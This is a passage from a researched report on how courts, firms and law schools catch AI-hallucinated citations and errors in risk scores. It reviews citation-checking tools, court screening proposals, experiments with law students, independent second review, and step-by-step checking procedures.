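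Clearbrief scores how closely each source matches the sentence that cites it. According to LawNext's *Clearbrief launches cite check report* (2025), Clearbrief doesn't use generative AI, so it can't invent supporting text, and it can match Westlaw-only citation numbers to its own collection of cases. That would fill an important gap in the free databases. But a case could still score high if it covers the right topic and supports the wrong conclusion.

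Legal publishers also try to stop invented citations from spreading. According to UNC Law Library, when a real decision discusses fake cases, Westlaw doesn't link the citations and adds a notice within a day or two saying they are unverified. This protects researchers who might otherwise copy a fake citation from a genuine ruling.

Some courts are starting to use similar software. Minnesota Lawyer reports that the Los Angeles County Superior Court has announced a pilot of a vendor's AI tool. LawSnap's *AI Court Adoption* (2026) identifies the vendor as Learned Hand and says its tool is meant to flag lawyers' misrepresentations and to draft orders. Another company, eCourtDate, sells courts a program that screens filings and refers doubtful ones to a person, according to its *AI Detection* page.

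People who have citation-checking software may not use it. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Judge Wingate said his withdrawn order should have gone through a citation-checking tool before release.

Neither LePhantomCite nor *Is this Citation on Point?* tested any of these commercial products. Black advises buyers to ask about accuracy, but her column gives no figures. LePhantomCite's data are public, so a court or firm could test a product on them, though it should add some private examples in case the vendor has tuned the product to the public ones.

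A citation check can also miss errors if an AI tool edits the brief afterward. In Maryland, two law partners told a federal judge that they had researched their cases in Westlaw, then used an AI tool to edit the briefs, and that the tool had introduced the misquotations. The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* (2026) reports that the firm has stopped using the tool on documents with case citations. A check before the edit would have missed the new errors, as in the Louisiana case where Claude rewrote a brief after a clerk had checked it.

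### Does a clean report make lawyers careless?

A lawyer can use a report with no flags as an excuse not to read the cases. Clearbrief quotes an email in which a lawyer passed on a Westlaw analysis of a brief and wrote that it "didn't flag us for any obviously bad case law". The lawyer said the tool was mainly for suggesting stronger cases, so the lack of flags was weak evidence that the existing citations were sound.

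The risk is probably greatest with the simplest checkers. A program that only checks whether cases exist would have passed the Sixth Circuit brief in *Farris*, which began as a CoCounsel draft, because every case it cited was real. A checker that flags 20 citations in every brief is less likely to produce a clean report, but its users may learn to dismiss the flags.

Neither benchmark measured whether lawyers read less after a clean report. The closest evidence is the Los Angeles experiment, in which law students did better overall with an AI program but accepted some wrong answers they would probably have avoided without it. A lawyer with a clean report might behave the same way.

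From the start of 2027, the Tenth Circuit will require lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation, according to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026). Judges will be able to strike a filing or dismiss an appeal for a violation. Lawyers can still use citation-checking software to decide which cases to read first, but a clean report won't satisfy the rule.

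### Should courts screen every filing?

The best argument for routine screening is that opponents and judges often have to find the errors now. The Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson suggest in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that courts flag possible problems at or before filing. Clerks could then spend more time helping people who have no lawyer. Even a basic lookup would have caught Feldman's 14 invented cases before his opponent had to find them.

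Screening would also somewhat ease the burden on opposing lawyers. Black describes a New York appeal, *Landberg v. City of New York*, in which a judge criticised a lawyer for failing to report the other side's false citations. A small firm may not have the time or the database access to check everything its opponent files.

A court can't safely reject every filing that cites a case its database lacks. Liu and colleagues searched CourtListener for 27,949 citations from federal appeal briefs written before ChatGPT and couldn't find 2,854 of them, or about 10%. At that rate, a brief with 48 good citations would trigger about five false alarms. Self-represented litigants without a paid database would have the most trouble answering them.

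Walter (2026), in *Why AI disclosure rules do not stop hallucinated citations and what could*, proposes that filers submit the cited cases along with the brief, so that software can review both on arrival. This would get around the gaps in free databases and encourage filers to open the cases. According to Charlotin's database, a federal judge in Montana has already ordered a self-represented litigant to file paper copies of every cited authority. Requiring all filers to submit the cases they cite would be expensive for those who have to pay for unpublished decisions.

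In a less demanding version, the court would ask filers only about the cases its program can't find. The filer could supply a copy, correct the citation or withdraw it before the other side has to respond. The program could also search for quotations wherever it has the text. People should still check for misdescribed holdings for now, because even GPT-5 missed one in six in the Princeton test.

Screening could create false reassurance if lawyers argued that the court had approved their citations, or if judges stopped checking them. The court's notice should list what the program didn't check and state that passing the screen is no defence to sanctions. With such a notice, routine screening for non-existent cases seems worth trying, because the lookup requires few resources and a false alarm harms the filer much less than an invented case can harm the other side.

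## Which training and review practices help people catch AI errors?

Software can flag suspicious citations, but someone still has to decide which ones are wrong. Researchers know little about how to make people better at this. Most experiments with legal AI tools measure the speed and quality of people's work, and few measure how often people notice the tool's mistakes. The most direct test of a way to catch more AI errors took place outside law, with members of the public swapping ingredients in meals.

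The table ranks practices by the strength of their evidence, strongest first, not by how much each might help. Independent second review could well be more useful than some of the practices above it.

| Practice | Best evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying the AI's answer, or deciding before seeing it | Randomised experiment with 199 members of the public | People followed wrong advice less often, but still did worse than people without AI |
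| Showing the source next to each AI recommendation | Randomised experiment with 66 law students | Better decisions overall, though some students accepted wrong recommendations |
| Using a tool that searches a legal database | Randomised experiment with 127 law students | Fewer fabrications than with a model that had no database, but the numbers are small |
| Strict training and supervision for staff who score risk | Comparison of two American states | Better predictions in the stricter state, possibly for other reasons |
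| Independent second review | Arithmetic, and some data on how often reviewers disagree | Should catch many more errors if the reviewers really are independent |
| Practice with fabricated citations | Survey of 380 law students | Students who had come across fakes reported more checking, but the cause is unclear |
| Compulsory AI courses for lawyers | Apparently none | Unknown |

### Experiments with law students

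*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI help with legal analysis. In the trial, GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), a later trial with newer tools, found clearer gains in quality. The trial gave 127 law students six tasks, such as writing to a client, analysing a complaint and drafting a contract. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with Vincent AI and two with o1-preview, according to *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025). Vincent AI is vLex's retrieval-based tool. OpenAI's o1-preview is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, but it had no legal database.

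The quality and speed figures in the table come from LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025). The fabrication counts are the researchers' own, quoted in vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025).

| | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in quality, in four of the six tasks | | 8% to 15% | 10% to 28% |
| Time saved, in five of the six tasks | | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% |
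| Fabrications in the finished work | 4 | 3 | 11 |

If every student finished, each column covers 254 pieces of work, with about one fabrication per 23 pieces with o1-preview and one per 64 without AI. Counts this small can easily differ by chance. If o1-preview made no difference, a gap at least as wide as 11 to 4 would still occur about 12% of the time. vLex's advertised claim that Vincent fabricated less than humans did rests on a difference of one fabrication.

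The researchers counted only the fabrications left in the finished work, not how many each tool produced or how many the students removed. Vincent may therefore have made fewer errors or just made them easier to spot. J.J. Prescott, one of the researchers, told Needham that "by and large you're not any worse off using AI as a tool". That fairly summarizes the grades, but a court is likely to care more about one invented case than about clearer prose.

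The advantage of specialist tools may also have shrunk since then. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that in a test of tools from July 2025, ChatGPT answered 80% of legal research questions accurately, and the specialist tools answered 78% to 81% accurately.

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) tested AI highlighting and one-sentence AI summaries with 206 law students. Highlighting saved time, but summaries alone did not. Students who got both were faster than those without AI but slower than those with highlighting alone. The complaints they read were chosen from the 58 out of 100 whose AI summaries two lawyers had both rated good enough to publish. No student saw a bad summary, so the trial can't show whether either kind of help makes errors easier or harder to catch.

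Nielsen and colleagues built on an earlier study that came closer to answering this question. Two legally trained employees in that study checked AI summaries for correctness. One form of highlighting cut their time per document from 148 seconds to 83, and they said it made them trust the summaries more. But the study did not measure how well they checked, so they may have been working more efficiently or missing errors.

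There is some evidence that a summary is a poor substitute for the case. In *Law or Flaw*, Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek (2026) randomly gave criminal justice undergraduates either an excerpt from a real decision or an AI summary of it, then asked both groups the same questions. Students with the summary could not answer fully or correctly. A missing detail is hard to notice without the original, which is one reason to read the case even when the tool summarizes it.

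A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) read the cases cited by the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis and found that they often didn't support the stated principle, even though the tools' text sounded reasonable.

### The Minnesota trial

Many lawyers fear that people who let AI do the first reading won't understand the material well enough to catch mistakes later. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, law professors at the University of Minnesota, tested part of this fear with about 100 law students. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, describes the four tasks:

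1. Students had up to 75 minutes to combine five sources on an unfamiliar area of property law into a memo setting out the rule. Half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. All students answered six multiple-choice questions in 10 minutes, without AI or the sources.
3. They had up to 60 minutes to apply the rule to a new set of facts. Nobody had AI, but they could consult their own first memo.
4. Everyone used Gemini to revise the second memo, with a limit of 20 minutes.

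The students who started with AI did better at the third task, although the professors had expected them to do worse. According to Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, AI had improved their first memos by 50% to 70%. Schwarcz said in *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association podcast interview, that the advantage on the third task disappears after accounting for the quality of the first memo. He concludes that AI helped students understand the law and that this understanding carried over.

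A simpler explanation for at least part of the result is that the students had their first memos open during the third task, so those who had used AI were working from better notes. The closed-book questions test understanding more cleanly, and Midwest Frontier AI reports only that early AI use did no harm on those questions. That is still reassuring, because the professors had expected harm.

These students also used AI unusually carefully, because the researchers told them to read the sources, check the AI's answer against them and ask it follow-up questions. The trial's results are no reason to think a lawyer can safely paste in five cases and file the answer without these checks.

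In the last task, weak drafts often improved when students revised them with AI, but some of the strongest got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left accepted changes that made precise wording vaguer, though he called this speculation. People rereading their own work know what they meant, so they can easily miss a small change in meaning.

Part of the pattern could also come from luck in the grading. Even if the quality of their work stays the same, students whose drafts were marked generously will tend to score lower next time, and those marked harshly will tend to score higher. Every student revised with AI, so there was no comparison group to show how large this effect was. However, Nielsen and colleagues cite an earlier study of exams in which AI also helped weaker students more than stronger ones, so luck may not explain the whole pattern.

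The professors advise lawyers not to use AI when they are exhausted or under an artificially tight deadline. This advice is sensible, but the trial didn't test the effect of either condition. Midwest Frontier AI mentions a federal prosecutor with a 30-year career who reportedly used AI to catch up on a filing in 2026 and later resigned.

Results from experiments on students may not apply to practising lawyers. Students know less law, so they may miss an error that a specialist would find obvious. But they may also check more carefully, because they know researchers will grade their work and they don't have other clients waiting. Most importantly, a three-hour experiment can't show how people review a tool's output after it has worked well for a year. The lawyer in *Farris* had practised for four decades and still filed false quotations, so experience alone isn't enough. A useful next study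 would give working lawyers a brief with planted errors on an ordinary working day.

### Does training help?

Guidance on how to use AI can greatly improve learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which 95 undergraduates reviewed material on construction engineering. Using AI with a structured way of asking questions raised scores on a later test by 0.86 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 80th percentile. Using AI without that structure raised scores by only 0.09 standard deviations. The students took the test without AI, so it measured what they had learned, not whether they could spot AI errors.

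Evidence from medicine suggests that training prevents fewer errors than interrupting people as they make a decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites studies in which interrupting doctors during a diagnosis, for example with a checklist or a pause, improved accuracy more than teaching them about common thinking mistakes. The same may be true of lawyers, since several whom judges sanctioned already knew that AI can invent cases.

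Knowing the penalty doesn't seem to be enough to make people check AI output consistently. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 law students in India. About 82% knew that submitting invented cases could lead to contempt of court, but 53% said they only sometimes checked AI output. About 71% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

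Students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for students who had never seen one. John and colleagues suggest that a bad experience may make people more careful, though they acknowledge that their survey can't establish this. It is at least as plausible that careful checking led students to notice more fabricated citations, since those who never open the cases could miss the fakes. The students also volunteered for the survey and rated themselves, so the averages may not describe Indian law students in general.

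If experience does help, law schools could provide it safely. John and colleagues propose classes in which students hunt for errors in AI output. The test set from Liu and colleagues would suit these classes because its citations are already labelled as good or bad. Each student could check a few excerpts and then see which errors they had missed. Lawyers rarely get this feedback in practice, because an uncaught error looks the same as a correct citation. Nobody seems to have tested whether such exercises improve checking months later.

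There also appears to be no published evaluation of a compulsory AI course for lawyers. Attendance figures and satisfaction surveys wouldn't show whether a course helps lawyers catch AI errors. A state bar could test this by admitting lawyers to a course in random order and giving everyone the same faulty brief to check three months after the first group finishes. Comparing that group with the lawyers still waiting for the course would separate the course's effect from other influences, such as news stories about sanctions.

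The evidence for training staff who score risk tools is somewhat better. California and Texas both require staff to assess imprisoned sex offenders with Static-99, a widely used risk scale, or its revised version. California allows only certified trainers to teach it, tests staff afterwards and by law retrains them every two years. Ideally, an experienced scorer also reviews a new scorer's first 10 to 20 cases. The scores have predicted reoffending very well in California but worse than average in Texas.

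That comparison is encouraging but weak, because the two states have different prisoners and policies and the studies used different methods. Even if California's system explains the difference, nobody knows whether the certification, the tests, the retraining or the case reviews were responsible. This matters to a court with little money, because reviewing a new employee's first 10 cases is much cheaper than running a statewide certification scheme.

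Refresher training seems worth testing first, because long-serving staff did worse than newer colleagues in the study of California's youth assessment tool. An agency could randomly choose which staff get a refresher, then have everyone score the same files. In the California study, 59% of staff scored with good accuracy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that share to 80%, an agency would need about 70 people in each group, which a large state could manage.

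### Independent second review

Suppose each of two people who check a brief misses 20% of the errors. If the second person's misses have nothing to do with the first person's, only 20% of 20%, or 4%, get past both. If the second person simply trusts the first, the review adds nothing and 20% get through. In general:

Share of errors missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

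If the first reviewer misses 20% of errors and the second misses half of those, 10% of errors go undetected. The figure would be 4% if the second reviewer missed only a fifth of what the first missed. To get close to 4%, a firm has to keep the second reviewer from seeing the first one's notes, ticks or conclusions. Emailing the second reviewer "I've checked these, please take a quick look" defeats much of the purpose of a second review.

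Even reviewers who never speak to each other tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose there are 100 errors, 80 easy and 20 hard, and each reviewer misses 5% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones, or 20 in total. Two reviewers would together miss almost none of the easy errors but 64% of the hard ones, so about 13 errors would remain, compared with four if all the errors were equally hard to catch. Adding a third reviewer of the same kind would still leave about 10.

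It may therefore help if the second reviewer uses a different method from the first. One reviewer could look up each citation in the brief, while the other reads the cases first, writes down what each one decided and only then reads the brief. A program that searches for quotations adds another method, and its results aren't affected by boredom or by what everyone remembers a familiar case saying. No study seems to have compared these combinations in legal work.

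Independent reviewers can disagree even when they follow detailed written guidelines. In the Los Angeles study of default judgments, Worledge and colleagues had law students label 188 debt cases using such guidelines. The students agreed in 97% of cases about whether the creditor had properly shown who had owned the debt, but in only 88% about whether it had proved the last payment date and sued in time. The researchers then added a third reader and took the majority view.

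When two readers disagree, a supervisor knows which answers to check. If they make independent mistakes at the same rate, 88% agreement on a yes-or-no question implies that each is wrong about 6% of the time. Both would be wrong in only about one case in 240, so resolving the disagreements would remove nearly all the errors. But the students had the same guidelines and the same trainer, so they probably shared some mistakes that comparing their answers could not reveal.

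The students took about 14 minutes per case, while the court's lawyers spend about four. Giving a second 14-minute reading to each of the 30,000 requests the court may receive each year would take about 7,000 hours, or the work of three or four full-time employees. Few courts could afford the extra staff, so they would have to choose which cases get a second reading.

Judge Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently. The rule fits this arithmetic, but he has published no data on whether it works. A judge could test it with little effort by counting the errors that only the second clerk found. If the count stays at zero for months, either the first clerk is excellent or the second is relying on the first clerk's work.

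### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept an easy answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include using checklists and having to consider another diagnosis. With AI, the simplest version is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer.

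Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestions with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong because it had missed the main source of carbohydrates. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others either made their own choice first and could change it after seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

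| | No AI | AI's answer shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, 64% of people who saw its answer immediately followed it, compared with 48% of people in the forcing designs. People who had no AI got 49% of these questions right, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so a short delay may work about as well as deciding first, or the experiment may have been too small to show a difference.

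Forcing made almost no difference to the total score. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people got about 67% of questions correct with forcing and 72% without it, so some of them were probably rejecting good advice. This trade-off is often worthwhile in legal research, because doubting a genuine citation wastes only a few minutes of a lawyer's time, while trusting a false one may lose the case. It is less clearly worthwhile for a bail judge, since wrongly rejecting good advice can put someone in jail.

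People also rated the forcing designs as more complicated, and those who enjoy demanding mental work gained more from them. A busy clerk may try to get around the extra step, for example by typing a random first answer to see the AI's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* warns that too much disruption can lower performance. It would therefore make sense to save the step for decisions where an error would do serious harm.

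Applying the idea to law takes some guesswork, because the participants were not experts and a mistake about carbohydrates had no consequences. Someone checking a cited case could read the decision and write down its holding before rereading the brief's description of it. A judge could note a provisional outcome and the main reason for it before opening a draft ruling. Neither version appears to have been tested in a court or law firm.

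### A procedure for checking a brief

The steps below are based on these findings and on the failures described in sanctions orders. No trial has tested the whole procedure, and most of the steps are untested too.

| Step | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Finish all AI drafting and editing, then lock the text. | An AI edit adds errors after the check | Untested, though several court cases show the danger |
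| 2. List every citation and put one person's name next to each. | Everyone assumes that someone else has checked | Untested |
| 3. Find each case in a legal database and save a copy. | The case does not exist | Untested as a routine, but it exposes nearly all invented cases if someone does it |
| 4. Search the copy for every quotation. | The case is real but the quotation is false | Tested in software, not as a routine for lawyers |
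| 5. Read the relevant part and write down what the court decided, then compare that with the brief. | The brief misdescribes the case | Forcing tested only outside law |
| 6. Check whether later courts have overruled the case. | The case is no longer good law | Untested as a routine |
| 7. Have a second person repeat steps 3 to 6 for the most important cases without seeing the first person's notes. | The first checker missed something | Supported by arithmetic, untested in law firms |
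| 8. Compare the file about to go to court with the locked version. | Someone files an earlier draft or makes a late change | Untested |

Checking a brief with 20 citations this way takes nearly seven hours at 20 minutes per case, and rereading the five most important cases takes another hour and 40 minutes. The cases to reread are those the argument depends on and any that seem too good to be true; the invented *Mack* decision in the Chicago lead-paint case fit both descriptions.

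A lawyer who runs out of time should shorten the brief instead of citing unread cases. If the brief cites 20 cases, looking them up at two minutes each would take about 40 minutes and expose most of the invented ones. The lawyer could then read the eight strongest cases in under three hours and cut the other 12. Most judges would probably prefer eight sound authorities to 20 doubtful ones.

Checking only the answers that an AI seems unsure about saves time but can miss most of its errors. John and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI 60 questions each about Indian contract law, and had each tool rate its confidence from 1 to 10. The tools gave 40 wrong answers in total, and 32 of them came with a rating of 9 or 10, including all 19 of Meta AI's. The researchers had told the tools to answer like a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which may have raised the ratings, but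 lawyers often ask for definite answers too.

An automatic citation checker can serve as an extra reviewer. In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 missed about 16% of the planted errors. If a person who misses 20% of errors checked the same citations, the two together would miss about 3% if their misses were independent, and more if both struggle with the same hard cases. The person should preferably finish reviewing before looking at the program's results, to avoid reading only the flagged cases.

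Lawyers who work alone have nobody else to do step 7. Two solo lawyers could swap briefs if each protects the other's confidential information and neither has a conflict of interest. Otherwise, a lawyer could repeat the most important checks the next day from a clean list of citations. This is a weaker safeguard because the same person is likely to misread a case in the same way twice.

### A procedure for checking a risk score

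Unlike a brief, which contains its own citations, a risk score seldom shows where its answers came from, so the review procedure starts with the person's record.

| Step | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Match the name, date of birth and case number with the court's file. | Staff score someone else's record | Untested |
| 2. Next to each answer, note the document and line that support it. | Staff overlook a conviction or misread a sentence | Untested for risk scores |
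| 3. Let software calculate the score, using a formula that outsiders have tested. | Arithmetic and coding mistakes | The PATTERN review showed that independent recalculation finds coding mistakes |
| 4. Have a second person score a random sample, and any case close to a cut-off, without seeing the first answers. | Staff misread a rule or drift away from the manual | Researchers use this to measure errors, but its effect on later scoring is untested |
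| 5. Give the answers to the defence and prosecution before the hearing. | The people who know the record best never see the form | Untested |
| 6. Have the judge note a provisional decision before seeing the score. | The judge accepts a wrong score | Tested only outside law |
| 7. Set a deadline for correcting and replacing a form that someone has shown to be wrong. | A known mistake stays on file | Untested |

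Noting the source of each answer makes the later steps much faster. In the earlier shoplifter example, the staff member would have written "released after 10 days" next to the question about sentences. A colleague who knows that the manual counts the sentence imposed would see the problem at once. If the staff member had written only "no", the colleague would have to search the whole record again.

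For tools with a public formula, software could also help choose which cases to recheck. It could change one answer at a time and list the changes that would alter the recommendation. If a missed jail sentence would move someone from supervised release to detention, for example, a colleague should reread that part of the record. A case in which no single mistake could change the recommendation would be rechecked only if it was in the random sample. This would direct attention to the errors that affect people's freedom, but the random sample is still necessary because it is the only part of the review that measures the overall error rate.

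Even a large county could check a 10% sample of its assessments. San Francisco had 8,134 assessments in 2025, so checking 813 of them at 20 minutes each would take about 270 hours, or roughly seven weeks of one person's time. If 5% of the sampled assessments contained a mistake, the county could be 95% confident that the true rate was between about 4% and 7%.

The judge's provisional decision is the most debatable step. It could help a judge notice that a score doesn't fit the record, but it could also make the judge less willing to accept good advice. If it encourages overrides, it could do harm in places like the city Angelova and colleagues studied, where most judges' overrides made matters worse. Before requiring it of every judge, a court should try it in a random half of cases and compare missed court dates, new arrests and the number of people detained between the two halves.

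Disclosure to both sides is easier to defend because it takes little effort and uses knowledge that the court's staff lack. Glenn Rodríguez spotted a wrongly ticked box on his own COMPAS form, and a deadline for corrections might have got it fixed before his next parole hearing.
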